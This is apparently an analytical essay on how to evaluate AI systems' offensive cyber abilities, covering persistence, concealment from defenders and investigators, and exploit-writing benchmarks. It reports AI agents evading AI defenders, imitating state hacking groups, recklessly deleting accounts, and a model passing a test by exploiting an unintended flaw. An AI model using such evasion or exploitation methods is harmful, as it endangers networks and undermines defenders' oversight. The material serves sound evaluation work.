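A claim that an AI system "stayed undetected for 60 days" needs a description of who was watching, and how. As a simple control, the evaluators could run a crude, noisy intruder against the same defenders and report how long it goes undetected. If a free hacking tool also goes undetected for 60 days, the AI system's result is very weak evidence of skill.

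### How many days of testing are enough

Suppose defenders have the same chance p of finding the intruder each day, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The chance that the intruder is still undiscovered after n days is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, about 16% of operations would last 180 days. For an operation to have an even chance of lasting that long, p has to be about 0.384%.

| Daily chance of discovery | Still hidden after 30 days | After 180 days | After a year |
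|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 1% | 74% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.38% | 89% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 84% | 69% |

The table shows why short tests overstate an intruder's ability to keep its access. Over 30 days, a system with a 1% daily risk doesn't look much worse than one with a 0.38% risk. Over a year, the second is about ten times as likely to survive.

Evaluators would need about 780 test-days without a discovery, for example 26 runs of 30 days, to say with 95% confidence that a system's daily risk of discovery is no higher than 0.38%. If the true risk were 0.384%, the chance of going N days without a discovery would be 0.99616^N, which falls to 5% at about 780 days.

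A single clean run of 30 days is weak evidence of sustained access. At the same level of confidence, it rules out only daily risks above about 9.5%, and a system with that risk would have roughly a one in 64 million chance of lasting 180 days.

A system with a daily discovery risk of 0.1%, about a quarter of what the test allows, would still be discovered at least once in 780 days more than half the time, so a discovery doesn't show that the system is bad. After one discovery, the evaluators would need roughly 1,230 test-days in total to support the same claim. Publishing an estimated rate with its range of uncertainty therefore makes more sense than announcing a pass or a fail.

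Showing that an AI system could match Volt Typhoon's longest stays would take far more testing. An even chance of lasting five years requires a daily risk of about 0.038%, and demonstrating a risk that low would take about 7,900 clean test-days. I doubt anyone will run such a test, so claims about multi-year access will have to rest on extrapolation, and whoever makes them should say so.

### Where the calculation breaks down

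The daily risk of detection changes over the course of an intrusion. An intruder is probably easiest to notice while it is moving between machines and stealing credentials, and hardest once its activity drops. Take a system with a 5% daily risk for its first ten days and 0.1% after that. It has about a 51% chance of going undetected for 180 days, slightly better than the system with a steady 0.38% risk. But month-long tests would badly underrate it, because defenders would find it in about 41% of 30-day runs, compared with 11% for the steady one.

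A test can also use too many short runs. Twenty-six runs of 30 days show nothing about what happens after day 30. If a company changes its passwords every 90 days or hires outside investigators once a year to search for intruders, none of the 780 test-days would include either event. Four runs of 180 days and two of 30 days would also total 780 days and would reveal much more about the later months, but with fewer separate attempts.

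The lack of independence between runs may be a worse problem, because copies of one model tend to have the same habits. If 26 copies face the same defenders on the same network, the runs may be closer to one observation than to 26. In real use, a defender who learned to recognise one of those habits could find every copy at about the same time. Varying the network and the defenders between runs helps, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour more varied.

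The formula covers only discovery, but an intruder can also lose its access by accident, when somebody replaces the machine it was using. If discovery and accidental loss each have a daily chance of 0.38%, the chance of still having access after 180 days is 25%, compared with 50% for discovery alone. Evaluators therefore need to record a rate for each.

### Real weeks or compressed time

The most realistic test leaves the model in a network for weeks of real time. The cost of running the model need not be a serious obstacle, because a patient intruder is idle most of the time. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, judging by the figures in Help Net Security. At that rate, a model that was active for an hour a day could complete 780 test-days for less than $9,000. Most of the expense would come from running realistic networks and paying people to watch them for months.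 Newer models may also have replaced the one under test by the end of a 180-day test.

The alternative is to compress time, so that six months of password changes, software updates and restarts happen within a few days. This tests reasonably well whether the model's ways back in survive those events, but it is a poor test of the daily risk of discovery, because human defenders don't speed up along with the network. A security team that would have had a week to investigate an odd login now has an hour or two, so converting the result into a rate per real day requires guesswork.

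Compressed time also makes it easier for the model to keep track of its goal. If the whole operation fits into one working session, the model may never have to resume its task from notes it wrote two months earlier. Even in a real-time test, if a member of staff restarts the agent each morning and reminds it what it was doing, that person is supplying the memory. The evaluators should report this as human help on the sustained access line of the profile.

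A sensible compromise would be to use time-compressed tests to find which routine events break a model's access, and then run a smaller number of real-time tests with defenders present.

### Networks that change

If a test network never changes, a password stolen on the first day still works on the last, so a model can keep its access by doing nothing. Evaluators can check for this by giving a stolen password to a simple program that only tests, once a day, whether the password still works. If that program still has access on day 30, the test doesn't measure persistence, and a model's success on it shouldn't count.

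Scheduled changes are the remedy, but they can also make a test misleading. If every password changes at midnight on Sunday, a model can learn the timetable. It couldn't do this as easily in a more realistic network, where staff put off updates and change some passwords early. Rebuilding every machine each night would be too much change, because it might defeat any intruder, including Equation, and a model's failure would be weak evidence of how it would perform against an ordinary company. The best basis for the schedule is probably the maintenance record of a similar real organisation, with some variation in the dates.

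These should be changes that staff would have made anyway. If defenders change passwords because they have found the intruder, the test measures how the intruder responds to discovery, which should be recorded on another line of the profile.

### Checking access and purpose

A model's own report that it still has access isn't enough, because it may be wrong or based on old information. Evaluators need fresh proof, which they can get by placing a new random value on a machine and checking whether the model can retrieve it, since the value won't be in anything the model saved earlier. The value should be stored where the sensitive data is, because reaching the engine company's reception computer doesn't show that the model can reach the designs.

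Frequent checks can distort a test. Each one forces the model to act, which gives defenders another chance to notice it, and also reminds the model of its task. Rare checks leave long periods when access could lapse and return unnoticed. Evaluators can address both problems by examining the compromised machines directly, from outside the simulation, and questioning the model only a few times at random.

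Testers also have to decide how to count it when a model loses its access and breaks in again. Volt Typhoon went back to the same organisations over periods of years, so re-entry is part of how states operate. But getting in five times through the same unrepaired flaw shows a different ability from keeping access throughout. The fairest record lists re-entries separately and notes whether the original flaw was still open.

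The evaluators also need to check that the model is still pursuing its goal, because an intruder that does nothing will rarely be detected. For an espionage task, they could add a revised engine design in the second month, under a different project name and on a different server, and see whether the model finds it. If it collects only the old files, it has kept its access but lost track of its goal. In a task that imitates preparation for a crisis, the model should mostly stay inactive, so the evaluators could send an instruction on an unannounced day and check whether it can promptly leave a harmless marker on a machine it was meant to keep access to.

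### What public tests have measured

The most direct public test is *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators placed models on machines that were assumed to be already compromised, so the score did not measure breaking in. Each model had to set up lasting access without knowing what would happen next. The evaluators then withdrew the model's original login and, depending on the task, stopped programs, restarted services or rebooted the machine. To succeed, the model had to prove again that it had access, without having disrupted the machine's normal operation.

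Five models were tested in the same standard software setup on 203 main tasks, and a task counted as a success if the model completed it in at least one of three attempts. Success rates ranged from 27.6% to 42.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring highest. It reached 44.8% with different software, but that figure excludes tasks that the software's safety rules blocked.

In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol established a working way back in on 48.3% of tasks, and it still worked after the last disruption on 44.8%. Most failures therefore came while the model was establishing access, and access that worked at the start usually survived. This is mildly worrying, because models have been improving quickly at this kind of technical problem.

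Chen and colleagues also ran 128 tasks with security controls switched on, and success rates fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%. They call this "active defense", but the controls blocked forbidden actions automatically and nobody was looking for the intruder, so there was no active defender in the sense used here. The test also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which beat the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so these scores may well understate what the newest models can do.

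*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with eight simulated company networks and 156 internal machines. Some machines restart periodically, and some networks have a simulated operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The best system, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow the first break-in. This test is closer to a real intrusion than a test on a single machine, but its score measures how much of the network a system took over. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't specifically measure whether access survives disruption.

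The better-known results provide even less evidence about persistence. AISI's December runs had medians of 15.4 and 42.6 hours and ended when the model recovered one administrator's credential. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion, and none of those scores measures how long access lasts.

On the sustained access line of the profile, *CyberPersistBench* supports "partly shown" for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often kept its access to an unmonitored machine through restarts and the loss of its first login. The AISI result is "not tested" there. None of these evaluations gives a value for p, because none had defenders searching a changing network for weeks while a model tried to stay in it.

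## Testing for concealment from defenders and investigators

The concealment line of the profile covers both hiding the intrusion from defenders and keeping investigators from learning who is behind it. An attacker can do either without the other, so an AI system needs a separate test for each.

Two well-known attacks show that hiding an intrusion and hiding who was behind it are separate achievements. In 2020 attackers slipped malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management product from the American company SolarWinds. Nobody exposed the operation for about nine months, but the US government publicly blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, four months after it was exposed. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include, about five weeks after the backdoor's release. Nobody has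 publicly established who put it there.

### Restraint during an operation

About 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the tampered updates. The White House later said the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of the networks open to them. Their code waited for up to two weeks before contacting its operators.

They may have left so many networks alone to avoid being exposed. If each network they pursued had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the whole operation, pursuing 109 of them would carry about a 10% risk of exposure, while pursuing all 18,000 would make exposure practically certain.

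Many cyber tests discourage restraint because they score a model by how many machines it takes over. To test restraint, evaluators could build a network with many machines that are easy to enter and only one that holds the ship-engine designs, then count the machines the model entered without needing to. A low count might mean that the model couldn't get into the others, so evaluators should also run the model with instructions to take over as many machines as possible.

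### How investigators work out who did it

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a matter of degree, in which investigators gradually reduce uncertainty. They often start with how the intruder got in, which logs and leftover files may show quite precisely. They then build a picture of the whole operation and the kind of attacker who could have run it. The question of who ordered the operation, and why, is furthest from the technical evidence and takes the most judgement to answer.

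Infrastructure is among the most useful technical traces. It consists of the servers and internet addresses that attackers use to send instructions and receive stolen data. Attackers tend to reuse it to save time and money, so investigators can connect one intrusion to another. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how the US Justice Department, in August 2026, seized the internet domains behind the scanning and relay systems of a hacking group that had operated since 2018. The group worked for a Chinese company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security.

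Reused code can also connect operations. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, a later piece of malicious software, because the two shared important modules that few people had. Shared code is much weaker evidence when many hackers use it.

Working patterns may reveal where the operators live. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers, American prosecutors noted that the hackers' control systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. File names and settings may suggest the operators' language, and a single mistake can expose a real name or address. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake, though investigators still use them to support other evidence.

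The choice of victim gives some evidence of motive. One espionage program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would be of little use to a credit-card thief. Knowing the motive can shorten the list of suspects considerably, but it rarely leaves only one.

Governments can add secret intelligence to technical evidence. When American investigators studied a foreign spying operation, discovered in 1998, that had broken into the US Defense Department and other bodies, they used intercepted communications and human sources as well as technical traces. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. This let them attribute the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Partly because of such methods, states have become better at attribution, and Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber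 attacks* that a lot of the significant activity has been attributed.

An AI agent would remove some of these traces but not others. It doesn't need to keep human working hours, and it can write its notes in any language. But somebody still has to obtain the servers, choose the victim and want the stolen data, and an intelligence service may intercept their discussions. Replacing human operators with AI therefore probably hides the operators better than it hides the government that employs them.

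Using AI can also create new evidence. If attackers reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer has a log of what they asked it to do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on a blog about AI and hacking, calls these logs the clearest source of information about AI use in attacks. It also warns that developers will have no such logs if attackers run an openly available model on their own machines. Lee adds that the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products. Some attackers have helped investigators by leaving the control consoles of their AI tools exposed to the internet, but investigators can't count on that continuing.

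### Planted evidence and invented people

Attackers may also try to shift the blame to someone else. In February 2018 a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Programming tools leave a hidden record in the software they produce, and the record in Olympic Destroyer matched the one in software from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

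Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the rest of the program had been built with newer tools than the record indicated. They concluded that someone had copied the record to frame Lazarus. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the Russian military intelligence unit behind Sandworm, a group known for destructive attacks.

The forgery failed because the false clue conflicted with a true one. An AI system that can check its own work might produce more consistent forgeries, although analysts could also use AI to check them. A test of this ability has to let analysts examine all the evidence together, because asking them to judge one planted clue alone would make forgery seem easier than it is.

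Using the invented identity Jia Tan, the XZ Utils attacker began contributing useful work to the project in 2021, gradually won the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish new versions. The attacker added the backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins on a machine he was testing took about half a second longer than they should have. Years of Jia Tan's messages and code are public, but they have not led to a public identification of the attacker. An intelligence service may know more than it has said.

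AI models might be well suited to this kind of long, slow operation, since having them write polite emails and small improvements for two years would cost very little. Keeping one invented person consistent for that long would be harder. The tests described below can't show whether models could do it, because the longest runs lasted only about six hours.

### The design of StealthBench

The most direct public attempt to measure concealment is *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, July 2026). The benchmark started with 11 real incidents from programmes that pay people to find flaws in companies' systems. In each incident, an AI agent found a real flaw but gave itself away or behaved recklessly. One agent discovered a secret key and then included it in a file that it uploaded to the target, and the key stopped working within hours.

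Dawson and Wood turned these incidents into 14 tasks. Each task contains a small web application with a flaw, a piece of text that proves the model has exploited the flaw, and a careful and a careless route to that text. They planned for eight models to attempt every task five times, a total of 560 runs. Technical failures led to reruns, and the final results cover 771 usable runs.

Three AI judges read the full record of each run and a description of what counts as a failure on that task. A run passes on stealth if at least two judges pass it. Each judge also gives a stealth score between 0 and 1.

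The benchmark reports three measures:

- **Safe success rate** is the share of all valid runs in which the model solves the task and passes on stealth.
- **Reckless solve rate** is the share of all valid runs in which it solves the task but fails on stealth.
- **Stealth@Solve** is the average stealth score over the solved runs only.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved the task in 95 of 117 valid runs. It passed on stealth in 63 of those 95 and failed in 32, so its safe success rate is 53.8% (63/117) and its reckless solve rate is 27.4% (32/117). The judges' average score for the 95 solved runs was 0.656.

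| Model | Solved / runs | Safe success | Reckless solves | Stealth@Solve | Safe success if every task counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 / 117 | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 91 / 99 | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 103 / 119 | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73 / 112 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 33 / 70 | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40% |
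| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41 / 70 | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 / 69 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 47 / 115 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 30% |

No model exceeded 54% on safe success, but a model can score low either because it is noisy or because it fails to solve the task. Dawson and Wood are therefore not quite right to conclude that even the best model fails to operate stealthily on nearly half its runs. Opus 4.8 fell short on 54 runs, and in 22 of those it didn't solve the task. Trinity has one of the lowest safe success rates in the table, yet it passed on stealth in about 85% of the runs it solved, compared with 66% for Opus 4.8.

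The last column, recalculated from the published results for each task, also shows that uneven numbers of attempts raised Opus 4.8's average. It had ten attempts at each of the seven tasks on which it succeeded safely at least once, but only five to nine at each of the seven on which it never did. If every task counts equally, its rate falls to 45%, and its lead over Nemotron shrinks from about 14 points to five.

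Results also varied greatly by task, from one that every model passed in every run to four on which no model achieved a single safe success. On one of those four, the models recovered the text in about 70% of runs but always used a receiving address that was persistent or traceable. Each task supposedly has a careful route, but the benchmark has no human results, so it is hard to tell how many skilled operators would have found it.

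### Habit, ability and good manners

StealthBench measures how the models behave by default more than how well they can hide. It instructed them to test a service for security problems and recover the text, without mentioning stealth. A model has little reason to conceal itself during what appears to be an authorised test. The evaluation cost about $345, so repeating it with an instruction to avoid detection would be cheap. Comparing the two sets of results would be more informative than either set alone.

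Some of the careless behaviour might survive such an instruction. Dawson and Wood examined eight reckless runs, chosen because the models had written down their reasoning. In one, Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but this referred to not wasting its limited number of requests. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the text safely, then altered an existing project for no reason. These examples can't show how common such lapses are, but they suggest that a model may identify the careful approach and still not take it.

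The test may also have underrated some systems. Sol ran with its reasoning setting switched off because the test software required it, so its low rank is weak evidence about what it can do. Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the benchmark.

No defender watched the models or responded to them. The judges saw every command and the models' notes to themselves, which a real security team wouldn't have. The judges could therefore fail a run that no defender would have noticed. They could also miss signs that appear only in the target's monitoring systems.

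Several tasks also reward avoiding damage to the target rather than concealment. In one, Trinity proved that it had found a flaw by creating a harmless new user account, and the judges gave it a perfect stealth score. Sol changed the existing accounts, then deleted all five, and received a zero. Deleting every account is conspicuous, but a real intruder might also avoid creating one, since administrators may watch for new accounts.

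All three judges agreed on about 88% of runs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.834, which is high. But judges who shared a mistaken idea of what defenders notice would also agree with each other. All three were models that had taken the test themselves, although they didn't know which model had produced each run. To check for shared mistakes, experienced human operators and defenders could grade a sample of runs without seeing the judges' verdicts.

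The capability profile should list concealment as "not tested" for all eight models, because the benchmark included no defenders or investigators and gave the models no reason to hide.

### AI agents that imitate named groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) did include an active defender. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to attack as one of five state-backed groups would: APT28 and Sandworm from Russian military intelligence, APT29 from Russia's foreign intelligence service (the SVR), the Chinese group APT41, and North Korea's Lazarus. They took the instructions for each role from the group's MITRE ATT&CK page.

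The attackers faced an AI defender on two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a hospital and a government agency in a military exercise. The defender was either Opus 4.6 itself or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. Five groups, two networks and two defenders gave 20 experiments, each lasting about six hours. The defender had advance warning of an attack and 30 minutes to prepare.

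On the company network, the attackers took over between two and 12 machines in every experiment. On the military network, they took over none, except for two machines in one experiment after the defender's session had ended. The researchers attribute the difference to how the military network separated its parts. The detection times matter more here, because the number of machines an attacker reached is a poor guide to how well it hid.

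The defenders noticed the attackers in 13 experiments, taking between eight minutes and about two hours. They never noticed the attackers in four, and the other three produced no usable detection time. The agents playing APT29 had instructions to practise "ultra-stealth" in operations lasting months or years, but the defenders noticed them all four times, once within 16 minutes. Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual methods of concealment, such as disguising traffic or removing traces.

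The agents found one effective way to hide. In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, they took over the defenders' machine-management software, so their commands looked like ordinary administration. This resembles Volt Typhoon's use of tools already on the network. However, the takeover worked because the people who built the network had left default passwords unchanged, and defenders who changed them largely contained the attacker.

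In one of the four undetected attacks, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the smaller defender detecting them, which shows the defender's weakness rather than the attacker's skill. In another, the attacker playing Lazarus controlled the whole company network within 84 minutes while Opus 4.6 detected nothing. This is more impressive, but the attack also relied on the default passwords.

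A fair grade for Opus 4.6 on avoiding notice is "partly shown", because it sometimes stayed hidden but the conditions were easy. A grade of "failed" would be too harsh because the agents' task was to compromise machines and complete the exercise, which gave them little reason to go slowly.

### Whether attribution by behaviour has collapsed

The study's subtitle refers to the "collapse" of attribution based on attackers' behaviour. The evidence comes from the company network, where 55% to 80% of the techniques each agent used also appeared in the ATT&CK profile of the group it was imitating. The figure was highest for APT29 (33 of 41 techniques) and lowest for Lazarus (21 of 38). Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

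But the study doesn't report how well each agent matched the other four groups. For APT28, 32 of 45 techniques matched, or 71%. If 32 of the 45 had also matched APT29, the comparison would give an analyst no reason to choose one group over the other. Such overlap is plausible because the study's lists for all five groups include logging in with valid accounts, attacking internet-facing software and searching through files.

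The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the researchers wrote each agent's instructions from an ATT&CK page and then graded the agent against the same page. A good match shows that the model can follow a description of a group, but not that it can fool an analyst who has studied the group for years, and no analysts took part. The agents also left out targeted phishing emails, custom malware, encrypted control channels and the removal of traces, which could have helped an analyst tell the groups apart.

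Balassone and colleagues also argue that if different states all used the same agent, investigators might be unable to tell them apart because the attacks would look alike. In all 20 experiments, the agents started with much the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group they were imitating, and left footprints that "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". Such similarity is a more plausible threat to attribution than perfect imitation, especially now that Chinese and North Korean groups have both adopted ARTEX. Still, many groups have long shared hacking tools, and investigators have coped by giving common tools less weight.

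The study supports the conclusion that a list of ATT&CK techniques is weak evidence of who carried out an attack, and that AI will probably make it weaker. It doesn't show that attribution would collapse, because it removed most of what investigators normally use, including rented servers to trace, a real motive and secret intelligence. The weakness of technique lists could still matter in a crisis, when a government may have to decide whom to blame before better evidence arrives.

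### What to record about the defenders

To test whether defenders notice an AI system, evaluators should record which alerts it triggered, which of those defenders acted on, and how long defenders took to recognise the intrusion.

An alert that nobody reads doesn't expose an intruder. Suppose a company's security software raises 200 false alarms a day and the staff have time to investigate 20 alerts, which they choose at random. If an intruder triggers 12 more alerts, the staff have about a 71% chance of investigating at least one of them. If the intruder triggers only three, the chance falls to about 27%. Evaluators therefore need to run the network without an intruder first to learn how many false alarms are normal.

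Defenders can detect an intruder without stopping it. The fastest detection in *Synthetic APTs* came after eight minutes, but the attacker in that experiment still went on to take over all 12 machines. As well as the detection, evaluators should record whether the defenders blocked the intruder, blocked something irrelevant or only wrote a report.

Time to detection needs a strict definition. Balassone and colleagues measured it up to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. An unread log entry could therefore count as detection, which would make an intruder look easier to detect than it was. The measurement should end when a defender first says that an intruder is probably present and can point to evidence that the intruder actually left behind.

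Calculations of time to detection should also include runs in which the defender never notices the intrusion, because those are the runs in which concealment worked best. On the company network in *Synthetic APTs*, the median time to detection was 35 minutes for the seven experiments in which the defender noticed. Including the three in which it never did raises the median to about 85 minutes.

Evaluators should run each model with and without an instruction to stay hidden, and the time limit should be long enough for a model to benefit from being patient.

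### A blind attribution exercise

None of these measures shows whether investigators could work out who was responsible. To test that, experienced analysts need to examine the evidence from several intrusions without knowing who carried them out. Human teams should carry out some of the intrusions and the AI system the rest. The system should be told to imitate a named group in some of its runs but not in others.

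The analysts should give a probability for each possible attacker, with "none of these" as an option. This would show whether an analyst who answered wrongly was confident or guessing. If they blame APT29 just as often when the agent has no instruction to imitate it, the imitation had no effect.

Suppose analysts see 20 intrusions by agents imitating five groups, with four intrusions per group, and have to say which group each agent was imitating. Someone guessing at random would get four right on average, and eight or more only about 3% of the time. A score well above chance would show that analysts can still tell the groups apart when AI imitates them. It wouldn't show that the analysts had been deceived, so the exercise also needs real human intrusions and the "none of these" option.

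Evaluators should run the exercise in stages. The analysts start with only the logs and leftover files, then receive records of the attacker's servers, and finally get information about who might have wanted the stolen data. If they are fooled at the first stage but correct their mistake by the last, the AI system has hidden its behaviour but not its sponsor. Information from spies and intercepted calls is difficult to simulate fairly, so a system that fools the analysts at every stage might still fail to fool a real intelligence service.

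Analysts should also examine pairs of intrusions at different companies and judge whether the same attacker was behind both. Project Sauron's operators made this difficult by using separate tools and servers for each victim. An AI system could do the same, but analysts might still link its intrusions through patterns of behavior that copies of one model share.

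## Testing for custom tools and previously unknown flaws

Project Sauron's operators could use separate tools for each victim because they wrote the tools themselves. An attacker who writes software can fit it to a target that no public tool handles, such as the machinery in the ship-engine company's factory. Security products look for signatures, or known patterns in hostile programs, and none exist yet for a new program. The attacker also controls where the tool is used. Someone who relies on a public tool may be caught because a stranger had used it carelessly.

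Custom tools take time and money to build and maintain. Someone has to write the program, test it on copies of the target's systems and repair it whenever the target updates its software. The tool loses value once someone discovers it, and it can reveal its owner, as the modules that Stuxnet shared with Duqu did.

### What state operations have used

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the standard example of the high end. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It used four Windows zero-days and two stolen digital certificates, which made its files appear to come from legitimate hardware companies. The zero-days only helped it spread and take control of Windows computers. The sabotage depended on detailed knowledge of the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, whose speeds it changed while showing the operators normal readings. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers but was harmless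 on nearly all of them because they weren't connected to the equipment it targeted.

In 2023 Kaspersky discovered a spying campaign against its employees' iPhones, which it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers used four zero-days, including one that relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. The attack arrived in a message that the owner didn't have to open. The attackers' code checked the phone before installing the spyware and removed traces of the message. The oldest signs of the campaign dated from 2019. Russia's security service blamed the United States, but Kaspersky didn't say who was responsible.

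Other state operations have succeeded with far fewer custom tools and previously unknown flaws. In 2017 Sandworm released NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. It entered Ukrainian companies through tampered accounting software. It then spread using an adapted version of a free password-stealing tool and attack code that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. The code exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The SolarWinds attackers wrote their own backdoor but did some of their later work with Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security testing. Volt Typhoon mostly used tools that were already on its victims' networks.

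Criminals can have zero-days too. In May 2023 the extortion gang Cl0p used one in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, taking whatever it found on the servers it could reach. Custom tools are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an operation to count as state-level.

### Four abilities that claims run together

Someone who says that a model "builds cyberweapons" may mean that it can adapt a public tool, write a working attack for a known flaw, find a new flaw, or chain several flaws together against a hardened target.

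Adapting a public tool means changing it to work on the target or to stop security products recognising it. State groups probably need to do this more often than they need zero-days, but there has been little public testing of it. The closest test is Irregular's set of short evasion challenges. The average score on these barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) and its successor, GPT-6 Astra (52%), even though it rose from 85% to 100% on the challenges in finding and exploiting flaws.

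Writing an attack for a known flaw is easier than finding and exploiting a new one, because the fix shows where the flaw was. Attacks on known flaws are much less useful against a target that installs fixes promptly.

New flaws vary widely in value, and many can crash a program without letting an attacker in. *CyberGym*, an earlier benchmark, asked AI agents to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The best agents reproduced only about 20%, but the work still turned up 34 zero-days. A count of zero-days is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it comes with a description of the software and of what each flaw lets an attacker do.

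Chaining flaws matters because well-protected products have several layers of defense. A browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, which limits what their code can reach. An attacker who takes control inside the sandbox usually needs at least one more flaw to get out. Anyone claiming that an AI system can chain flaws should state which layers were switched on.

### ExploitBench and the July comparison

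*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is the best public measure of how well AI models can attack known flaws. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, but no working attack. It then has 300 turns, each usually one round of thinking and one action, to get as far as it can through an ordered list of 16 achievements.

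| Level | What the model must demonstrate | Achievements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 |
| 3 | Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Locate, read and change memory outside it | 5 |
| 1 | Take over the program and run the attacker's own code | 2 |

A model gets full marks for a flaw if it uses the flaw to run its own code. The grading program sets fresh random values in each round, so a model can't pass by claiming success or by copying a fixed answer. In results Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 did so, with one flaw.

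In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the benchmark to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leading US models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The scores include credit for partial progress, so they are not success rates. A model that crashed V8 on every task and got no further would earn five of the 16 achievements each time, or 31%. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the leading US models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards.

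Models may score low on this benchmark partly because they give up too soon. Lee and Brumley thought the weaker models had reached a limit in their reasoning, partly because they often stalled with turns left. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested what happens when the software doesn't let a model stop, using the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an openly available model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 32.4% when it could stop at any time and 53.3% when it was prompted to continue for up to 2,000 turns.

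The score reached 67.0% when the software also restarted the model from a summary whenever it began stopping repeatedly, and marked its claims that something was impossible as unproven. A model that writes "this can't be done" in its notes seems to rely on that conclusion later. These 21 flaws are the easier half of the benchmark, so the figures aren't comparable with Kimi K3's, but they are a good reason not to treat 32.2% as Kimi K3's limit.

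### OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated its score. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different V8 flaw, worked out an attack on it and ran its own code. The random values in the grading program couldn't prevent this, because the attack really worked. But it worked only because the test used an old version of V8 in which the second flaw hadn't been fixed.

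OpenAI then built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, the 300-turn limit held Sol back, and it reached 11.5% with fewer limits, which is still less than a third of Astra's score.

The two benchmarks measure success differently, so the 61-point gap between Astra's scores does not show how much of its perfect score came from memory. The older benchmark gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts. The newer one tests whether a model can run its own code in V8 and official Chrome releases, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 flaws may not allow this. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) confused the two by describing ExploitBench, the older benchmark, as OpenAI's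 own set of 20 flaws, which could lead a reader to attach the perfect score to the newer flaws.

While working on the newer set, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. OpenAI also ran a test with 22 pieces of software similar to some it uses internally. All but one of the flaws in this test were unknown to the public. Given the source code, Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke one.

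The expert-led tests are the most important evidence because they tested whether Astra could find new flaws in widely deployed products. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra and check its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the products' source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

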